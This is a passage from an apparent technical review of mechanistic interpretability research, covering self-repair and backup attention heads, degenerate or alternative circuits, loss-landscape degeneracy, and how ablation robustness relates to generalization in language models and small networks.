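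The researchers tested whether the score would rank the eight known backup heads above the other heads. They report the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method applied to the intact model, 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time, and 0.581 for a version of EAP-IG adapted to whole heads. Its result fell to about 0.40 when, instead of the name movers, the researchers ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups become important specifically after the loss of the name movers.

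However, only four of the eight backups ranked among the first eight heads. Someone must also identify the main heads before using the method. To test the method on other mechanisms, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to repair, using four kinds of main head and three prompt formats. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

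Real backups are also easier to find than the one in the proof. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence reached 0.96 without any ablation. Ranking them by how closely the size of their outputs varied with the size of the name movers' outputs reached 0.93. The proof covers only methods that use each head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, but a researcher who already knows what a name mover does can look for other heads that behave like one.

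### Counterweights that are already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that an ablation "releases a gain rather than recruiting one", meaning that the components responsible for self-repair were already counteracting the main signal and do not switch on to compensate.

In the main experiment, four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the model's preference for the right verdict by 52.7 to 56.6%. The swap removes the signal for the right verdict and adds one for the wrong verdict, so neutralizing the neurons would probably reduce the preference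 less.

Instead of only removing the signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a)$$

They call $\lambda$ the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two activations, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. With $a = 6$ and $a' = 2$, a dose of 0 gives an activation of 4. An ordinary ablation, which sets the neuron to zero, is then a dose of −2 and overshoots the partner's activation. The same ablation would be a different dose for a different pair of statements. Some of the variation in measured self-repair could therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving different doses to different inputs.

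At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later part of the network supported the right verdict. These parts, which they call directions, are mostly single neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

This is the affine law. The term $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

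For a counterweight in Gemma 2 9B, the average intercept was about −0.22 and the slope −0.73. It contributed about −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 at the neutral dose and +0.51 after a full swap. The doses in between show its opposition weakening steadily as the core's signal falls. A researcher who tested only the two ends would see a neuron that seems to compensate for the lost signal.

The evidence supports a smooth response better than a straight line. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But those doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve or a simple interpolation predicted them better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays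 may differ elsewhere in the models.

They then tested the law on GPT-2 small by varying the signal from two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed it, all as counterweights. The steepest slope by far was −0.89, for a negative name mover, and the next steepest was −0.13, for a backup name mover.

### Where the accounts conflict

A straight line could come from a component that was dormant or from one that was already opposing the main signal. The ideal backup in Gong and colleagues' proof also follows the affine law. If $q$ can take values between 0 and 1, the backup contributes $(1 - q)w$, so its contribution rises in a straight line as the main signal falls. McGrath and colleagues' toy circuits have the same ambiguity. In both, $f$ rises by $u$ when $x$ disappears, from $-u$ to 0 in the erasure circuit and from 0 to $u$ in the self-repair circuit. If the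 rise is gradual, the slopes are equal and only the starting points differ.

Experiments must therefore also measure what a component contributes before the ablation. The eight backups in GPT-2 small contributed +0.57 logits in the intact model, so as a group they were already supporting the right name directly. Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, and the backups' outputs grew in size by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues predict this gradual response, but the backups are not simply releasing an opposition to the right name, because as a group they supported it from the start. Releasing an opposition describes a negative name mover much better.

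The studies disagree more directly about one backup, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable slope for it in their main analysis, although all ten heads had one with a different reference condition. The interventions also differed, since Gong and colleagues silenced three heads, while Ahmad and colleagues made two heads carry a signal for the other name. A head might respond when the name signal is missing but not when it is for the wrong name.

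Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in six Pythia models on indirect object identification. In each model, they weakened or ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then divided the repair into weaker suppression by two heads that normally lower the correct name's score, changes in all other heads and MLP blocks, and normalization. The table gives the results in logits, and a negative loss means that the margin rose.

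| Model | Contribution removed | Repair from weaker suppression | Repair from other components | Repair from normalization | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

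In the smallest model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' account. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it came from other components. These components may include further counterweights, so the column may not measure backup heads alone.

A second experiment gives better grounds for separating the two. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads, but left it available to the rest of the network. The suppression heads suppressed the name less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, while the suppression heads seem to respond to the retrieved name itself. A single direct connection from the retrieval heads is therefore unlikely to explain all self-repair, though the affine law is compatible with indirect routes.

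### What single ablations miss

Ablating heads in the 410M model gave a badly misleading result. The heads had supplied 0.80 logits of a margin of about 4.3, yet the margin rose slightly without them. A researcher who relied on the total effect would conclude that these heads did nothing or were even harmful. Backup heads can also appear to do nothing. EAP-IG, the method behind Sun's soft circuits and many of Li and Subramani's, was barely better than chance at finding backup heads when Gong and colleagues adapted it to heads.

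A mechanism with many parts can also look compact. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the activation of one neuron cut the preference for the right verdict by more than half. But some components relay part of that effect and others limit it, so a complete account of how the signal affects the verdict has to include them. The name movers in GPT-2 small likewise look like a three-head mechanism, but removing them leaves most of the margin intact.

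Checking a circuit's faithfulness may not expose the gap, because a circuit can reproduce the intact model's answers without including the model's backups. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires a circuit to respond to further ablations as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues ran this test by removing the name movers from both the whole model and a circuit that lacked the backups. The resulting changes in the margin differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24.

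Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, because finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair will not hide them. This argument is reasonable for the strongest components when repair is partial, but it doesn't cover borderline components, and it fails where repair is complete, as in the three smallest Pythia models.

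Self-repair can also distort measurements of consistency. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits on each of two inputs, and when it is ablated, other components restore 0.1 on one and 0.5 on the other. The head will appear important on the first input and irrelevant on the second, but this difference is caused by self-repair, not by a change of method. If early layers are repaired less than late ones, as in the models for tabular data, ablation may also overstate the importance of early, general components relative to late, task-specific ones. Lists of important components would then look more consistent and less specific than they should.

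Self-repair affects premise 1 less directly, because that premise is about different inputs, and ablation changes the model rather than its input. A model could use the same three name movers on every sentence and still have eight backups that matter only in ablation experiments. The backups would count against premise 1 only if they did the main heads' job on some ordinary inputs.

### Redundant or degenerate?

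Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, some backup heads move names without any ablation. The backup heads also began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that name movers and backup heads respond to a shared signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually act on it and remove it before the backup heads can respond.

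If so, the backups are better described as degenerate than as redundant. They can do the same job as the name movers, but they have different weights, are mostly in later layers and are active under different conditions. A detailed comparison of how the two groups select and copy names would strengthen the case. Removing both groups has a large effect, but as with combined lesions in brains, that effect does not show whether the backups are degenerate or redundant.

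Other forms of self-repair are neither redundancy nor degeneracy. When the name movers are ablated, negative name movers lower the correct name's score by less, but they do not take over the name movers' function of raising it. Normalization only rescales the signal that remains. A large amount of self-repair is therefore not evidence that a network has many alternative mechanisms for a task.

### Does self-repair go with generalization?

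No published study appears to have tested whether models with more self-repair generalize better. They plausibly might, because a backup that responds when the main heads fail might also help when an unusual input disrupts those heads. But McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects a model from damage that doesn't occur in normal use. They conjecture that it may instead be useful during training, if weight updates occasionally break a component. Repair that comes from normalization or counterweights could be a side effect with no such benefit.

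Gupta and colleagues' results are the most relevant to the question. All six Pythia models chose the right name at least 99% of the time, but the share of the removed contribution that they restored fell from more than 100% in the three smallest models to about 32% in the largest. High accuracy on the task therefore does not require much self-repair. The larger models still had backups. In the 12B model, preventing selected heads from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining attention heads outside the suppression pair was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel out.

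These tests used new sentences built from the same templates, so they measured only the weakest kind of generalization. The models also differed in size, which affects much more than self-repair. A better test would measure self-repair in several training runs of one model, such as the ten Pythia-160m runs that He and colleagues compared. Researchers could then check whether the runs with more self-repair do better on sentences that break the usual pattern, such as those where both names occur twice.

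## Different circuits that perform the same computation

Under premise 1, a model whose circuit changes from one kind of input to another has no general procedure. Sun interprets the circuits for addition this way. The argument fails if a discovery method can return different circuits for inputs that the model handles identically. To test for this, researchers need to change the inputs while keeping the task the same, then check both which connections the resulting circuits contain and what those circuits do.

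### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on copying. Each input consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training text, matched the bands for word length, and drew all the words in each input from a single band. A fifth, control condition mixed all four bands, with common words appearing more often. The rule is always the same, so a model with one general copying procedure could use it for rare and common words alike.

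They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five conditions and three datasets per condition. Their main discovery method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted input, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If this makes little difference to the output, ACDC deletes the connection.

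The table gives the average overlap between two circuits (the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one) and the average accuracy of a circuit when everything outside it is corrupted.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
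| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Yet the circuits worked almost as well on the other bands as on their own, so someone who looked only at structure might overestimate how separate the models' machinery for rare words is. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

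Most of the variation in structure was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 38.5% of their connections, even though a circuit from one dataset worked just as well on another.

The averages obscure one exception in the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the bigger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, where circuits again differed in structure and transferred well.

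Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70M. Connections that appeared in all five recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Keeping only the connections shared by all five circuits would therefore lose most of the mechanism in the 1.4B model, probably because ACDC chose different but interchangeable connections each time.

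Makou and colleagues also report that adding one band's specific connections to this strict core raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on that band. These gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections seem to include some that several bands share. This makes the result weaker evidence than it sounds, and harder to interpret than the direct comparison in the table.

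### Connections or components

An attention head can send its output to many later components, and a circuit may include only a few of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the discovery method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

In the 1.4B model, the strict core scored about 12% when evaluated at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the gap was 22 points. Source-level evaluation restores the connections that the circuit lacks, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect. It also hides the differences between circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently.

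### Would the test detect two different rules?

Good transfer would mean little if circuits always transferred, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorized answers. This confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules.

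The researchers then applied the same discovery method to these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. A circuit got 99.9% of answers right under its own rule and 58% under the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. So the method can detect different computations, at least when they use separate components in a small network.

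A further experiment replaced the residual-stream vector at the end of one input with the vector from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the second input's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the inputs came from the same band. However, the swaps that worked best were late in the network, where the vector may already encode the answer, so they are better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that the model finds the answer in the same way for each band. The models did process rare words somewhat differently, settling on the final answer in later layers.

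### What could make the circuits differ

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may each be adequate, or the model may have several independent pathways for copying. Only the third is degeneracy in the model itself. Their results directly support the first two but are only consistent with the third, which researchers could test by ablating several circuits together.

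One of their results counts somewhat against complete, separate pathways. Corrupting a circuit's connections while leaving all others intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. A second complete pathway outside the circuit would probably have kept working, although the corrupted signals might have drowned it out.

The study has other limits. The smallest own-band advantage it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection for all token positions at once, so it would miss bands that use the same connection at different positions. It would also miss different features inside the same component. The findings come from two simple tasks in one family of models.

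The five families of circuits in Sun's addition study don't by themselves show that there are five methods. A transfer test could help settle this by running the circuit for sums whose first number is longer on sums whose second number is longer. The case for different methods is stronger for addition than for copying, because Gemma's accuracy on addition changed sharply with the order of the numbers, while the four larger Pythia models copied words from every band at least 92.9% of the time.

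### Separate circuits for the same sentences

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same job. The method adjusts an on-off setting for every connection until a small set of connections performs the task with all the others set to zero. It then searches again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the earlier set.

One circuit for indirect object identification had 1,158 connections and another had 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Another circuit had just three connections, and when any one of the three was excluded, a different circuit that worked well could still be found.

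Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because several of them support the task at the same time in the intact model. They have weaker evidence for this than for each circuit being sufficient, because they tested each one with the rest of the network switched off, which is itself a massive ablation. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be one that the intact model relies on. With only the first circuit switched off, the model chose the right name just 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the few connections that the two circuits share are crucial, or the other connections interfere.

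Changing the form of the sentence can produce a different result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, some pairs of indirect object identification variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant's sentences. Failure in both directions is much better evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap between the circuits, whereas failure in one direction may only mean that one variant needs an extra step.

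The number of alternative circuits may also depend on how confident the model is in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons responsible for answers to ordinary questions in three families of language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

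### Enumerating every explanation

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found that 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

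For each circuit, the researchers looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted their activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, and not both" or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse".

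Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data could in principle determine a single value for it. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call a network's explanation non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations meet all the criteria for a good one. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less unused capacity.

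These counts overstate the number of separate mechanisms. A working circuit may still work with one more connection, and then both versions are counted. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so any correct algorithm for it is correct everywhere. The choice between explanations matters much more for addition, where a patchwork and column addition can disagree on longer numbers. The experiments show that the usual criteria can fail to single out an algorithm, but not how often this happens in a language model, which has far too many circuits to enumerate.

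### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head (a head that continues sequences such as the days of the week) lost its role just as a head in the last layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly stable throughout.

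To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers first worked out how the fully trained 160M model identifies the indirect object. Its heads play much the same roles in the same three steps as those in GPT-2 small, except that some of the last heads help by lowering the wrong name's score. At each earlier stage of training, the researchers identified the heads that had these roles at that point and ablated them. They then divided the effect by that of ablating every head that could have influenced the same step. A share of 80% would mean that the heads with the expected role produced most of the effect at that step.

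The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160M to 2.8B. They did not change dramatically when individual heads gained or lost their roles. This is good evidence that a division of labour can persist while the heads that carry it out are replaced. It is weaker evidence that the exact algorithm persists, because two heads could both copy names but select them differently. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

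This does not contradict premise 1, because training changes the weights, but it does show that the identity of a head is a poor criterion for the identity of an algorithm. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* suggests five respects in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- function, or what the parts do
- position, or where in the network they are
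- development, or when they appear in training
- relations, or how they interact with other parts
- configuration, or which region or structure of the space of weights they occupy

The name movers in Pythia-160m changed position but kept their function and their relations to the S-inhibition heads. Consistent localization is a correspondence of position. The paper argues that correspondence of function is probably the only kind that is strictly necessary, and that the other kinds, including position, add confidence. Its own study of heads that attend to the previous token measured their position and development, but not what the models did with the information these heads collected, so it could not confirm that the heads had the same function.

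### Many weights with the same loss

Loss-landscape degeneracy means that many settings of a network's weights give the same or nearly the same training loss. It differs from the degeneracy that Edelman and Gally described. In an attention head, for example, two of the matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, and the head still contains only one mechanism.

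*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which different weights can give the same function. According to this theory, training favours more degenerate solutions, which tend to be simpler and generalize better. The theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the set of weights below a loss threshold shrinks as that threshold falls.

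Take two models with two weights each, both learning the rule $y = x$. One computes $y = ax + b$ and the other computes $y = abx$. If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared errors are

$$L_1 = (a-1)^2 + b^2 \qquad\qquad L_2 = (ab-1)^2$$

The first model is perfect only at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. The second is perfect whenever $ab = 1$, which is a whole curve of solutions. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the area of the region where the loss is below $\varepsilon$, counting only values of $a$ between 0.5 and 2. When $\varepsilon$ is small,

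$$V_1(\varepsilon) = \pi\varepsilon \qquad\qquad V_2(\varepsilon) \approx 2.8\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$$

The learning coefficient is the exponent of $\varepsilon$, so it is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second. If one demands a loss 100 times lower, the first region shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. In simple cases like these, the coefficient is

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(N - N_{\text{free}})$$

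where $N$ is the number of weights and $N_{\text{free}}$ is the number of ways to vary them without affecting the loss. Twice the coefficient therefore counts the weights that effectively matter, which is two in the first model and one in the second. With noisy data, the first model can fit the noise with both a slope and an intercept, but the second can adjust only a slope. This is the sense in which a more degenerate model is simpler and, if it fits the data equally well, should generalize better.

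It is uncertain how well this theory applies to large models. Bushnaq and colleagues note that its predictions apply straightforwardly only at the lowest possible loss, which researchers cannot assume a large network has reached. Different functions can also have the same training loss. For example, a model that gets only 47 + 38 wrong may have the same average error as one that gets only 41 + 32 wrong. The researchers therefore propose a behavioural loss, which measures how far a modified network's outputs are from the original's. They also propose measuring the coefficient at a small but nonzero loss, so that trivial differences don't count, but how small that loss should be is an open question.

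Their case for a link with generalization is theoretical and includes no test in large language models. Sharpness measures have been relatively successful at predicting generalization, but this supports the link only indirectly, because they are not learning coefficients. Like the generalization bounds, the link concerns only new data of the same kind as the training data, and a researcher could not use it to determine whether the same heads will matter on every sum.

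### The same function with different representations

In the model $y = abx$, the weights $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ give the same output for every input, whether or not it appeared in training, so no test of generalization can distinguish them. But a researcher who recorded the hidden value $ax$ would find it ten times larger with the second pair.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that the hidden activations of a linear network with one hidden layer can take almost any arrangement while its outputs on the training data stay the same. To illustrate this, they chose weights that make a plot of the hidden activations form an elephant. They did something similar in a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden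 activations and read them out differently.

Good performance on new data did not restrict the arrangement in the linear networks. Nor did tolerance of noisy inputs. Tolerance of noise in the weights did. In the two-weight model, adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight raises the expected loss by

$$(a^2 + b^2)\,\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$$

For small noise, that is about $2\sigma^2$ for the first pair of weights and $100\sigma^2$ for the second. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least sensitive to such noise all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations, and that this pattern reflects the structure of the task. An orderly representation may therefore result from a pressure for robust weights rather than a pressure to generalize.

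*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. Changes that preserve the function affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. Wider networks allow a greater range of patterns, up to a limit that does not depend on the function.

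Some of these changes don't affect ablation results. If a neuron's activation is multiplied by ten and its output weights are divided by ten, setting it to zero still removes the same contribution. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half its output weights, does change the results, because each copy will appear half as important. Adding two identical neurons with opposite output weights leaves the function unchanged because their contributions cancel, but ablating either one alone changes the output, so both would look important.

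Theiss and colleagues also identify conditions that remove this freedom. In the version of a network with the smallest weights, cancelling pairs drop out, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Common training methods favour small weights to some degree, which may be why trained networks often have more orderly representations than their function requires. But the proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer, and a transformer has many layers in which one component can offset another.

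## Concentrated and distributed solutions compared by how well they generalize

To learn which internal arrangements go with good generalization, researchers need to compare networks that perform alike in training but differently on new inputs. Comparing networks that compute the same function cannot show this, because they generalize equally well.

### Ablating units at random

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison with image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on labels they had partly or wholly shuffled. They then set units (neurons or whole channels) to zero in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels, although more shuffling did not always make a network more fragile.

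A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize them, so the researchers also trained 200 networks of identical design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. These networks differed only in starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. In another experiment, across 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

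Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, which makes a random unit more likely to matter. Suppose, for example, that a memorized answer needs five particular units. Removing a tenth of all units at random leaves all five intact only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). If instead 100 units all carry the signal for an answer, the same removal leaves about 90% of the signal, which is usually enough. Maini and colleagues later found that each mislabelled image depends on a handful of neurons, which is consistent with this explanation.

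A network can be robust to ablation without generalizing, however. Morcos and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the units during training. Even networks that had memorized shuffled labels then tolerated losing about that share of their units, and they failed much faster than the other networks only when more were removed. The researchers' explanation is that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by storing each item in several places. If they are right, training can produce redundancy in a network that has learned nothing general.

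Morcos and colleagues also measured generalization only on new images of the same kind as the training images, so they left open whether the relationship holds for other kinds of images.

### Removing units or removing directions

The comparison comes out the other way when researchers remove patterns of activity that many units share. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, looked for the main directions in a layer's activations, meaning the few combinations of units that best reproduce its activity on a batch of images. When they removed random units, they confirmed that memorizing networks were the more fragile. When they removed the main directions instead, the networks trained on correct labels suffered most. (One figure caption is worded confusingly, but the text is explicit about which networks were most vulnerable.)

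The two results are compatible. In the invented example, 100 units carry one signal along a single direction. Removing a few of those units has little effect, but removing the direction removes the signal from all of them. A network that stores each answer in its own five units has no shared direction whose removal would do as much damage.

Collins and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only a few main directions and discarding the rest. With one method of finding the directions, this harmed memorizing networks much more than the other networks. Across 96 networks trained on correct labels, robustness to this compression correlated with error on new images at −0.82, compared with −0.61 for robustness to random ablation.

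So a network that generalizes well can be concentrated in a few directions even when it is distributed over many units. Whether concentration is a good sign depends on whether a researcher counts directions or units.

Concentration, or how few parts performance depends on, also differs from consistency. Maini and colleagues' mislabelled images each depended on their own few neurons, so the mechanisms were concentrated but not consistent. A signal carried by the same 100 units on every image would be consistent without being concentrated. Neither 2018 study measured consistency, because both averaged the damage over many images, so their results can't show whether a consistent circuit generalizes well or badly. They do give a reason to doubt that a circuit's small size alone is evidence of generalization, though they concern neurons and channels in image classifiers, not attention heads.

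### Adding with several frequencies

Modular addition can be studied more closely, because researchers have worked out in detail how small networks do it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on this task with $p = 113$. The main model saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and eventually got nearly all the others right. It does this by turning addition into rotation:

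1. It places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kn/p$, where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. It stores the position as a cosine and a sine.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of $a + b$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. The output weights compare this position with that of every possible answer $c$. The comparison gives $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

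The model does this for several frequencies at once and adds the results. If $K$ is the set of frequencies and they all have equal weight, the score of an answer is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k\in K}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

With $p = 7$ there are only three distinct frequencies, so the sum is easy to write out. An answer's distance from the right one is the number of steps between them around the circle of seven numbers.

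| Distance from the right answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 above the runner-up with a single frequency but 3.5 above it with all three, because different wrong answers rank second for each frequency.

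The benefit is much greater when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$, one frequency leaves a gap of just 0.0015. The main model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which together leave a gap of about 2.4 if weighted equally. An answer eight steps from the correct one scores 0.998 on frequency 14 alone, but −0.990 on frequency 35.

One frequency would be enough to get every sum right if the network calculated without error, but the additional frequencies make the method more reliable when the calculation is noisy. The frequencies are degenerate rather than redundant, meaning that they do the same job but have different weaknesses. None is just a backup, since removing any one of the five significantly raised the model's loss.

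These parallel mechanisms would count against the model under Sun's argument from description length. But once one frequency has been described, specifying another takes only about six bits, enough to pick one of 56, plus the bits needed to describe how the network's weights implement it. The network generalizes almost perfectly with all five frequencies.

### Concentrated in directions, distributed over neurons

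In the same model, the mechanism is widely distributed across neurons but concentrated in a few directions. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed just one of the five frequencies, including 44 that followed frequency 14. Yet the output depends on only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss halved when Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, and the model did worse than guessing when they removed them. Collins and colleagues found the same vulnerability in image classifiers trained on correct labels.

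The mechanism is also consistent across inputs, because every frequency contributes its maximum to the correct answer on every sum. But it varies across training runs, since four other runs of the same design used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

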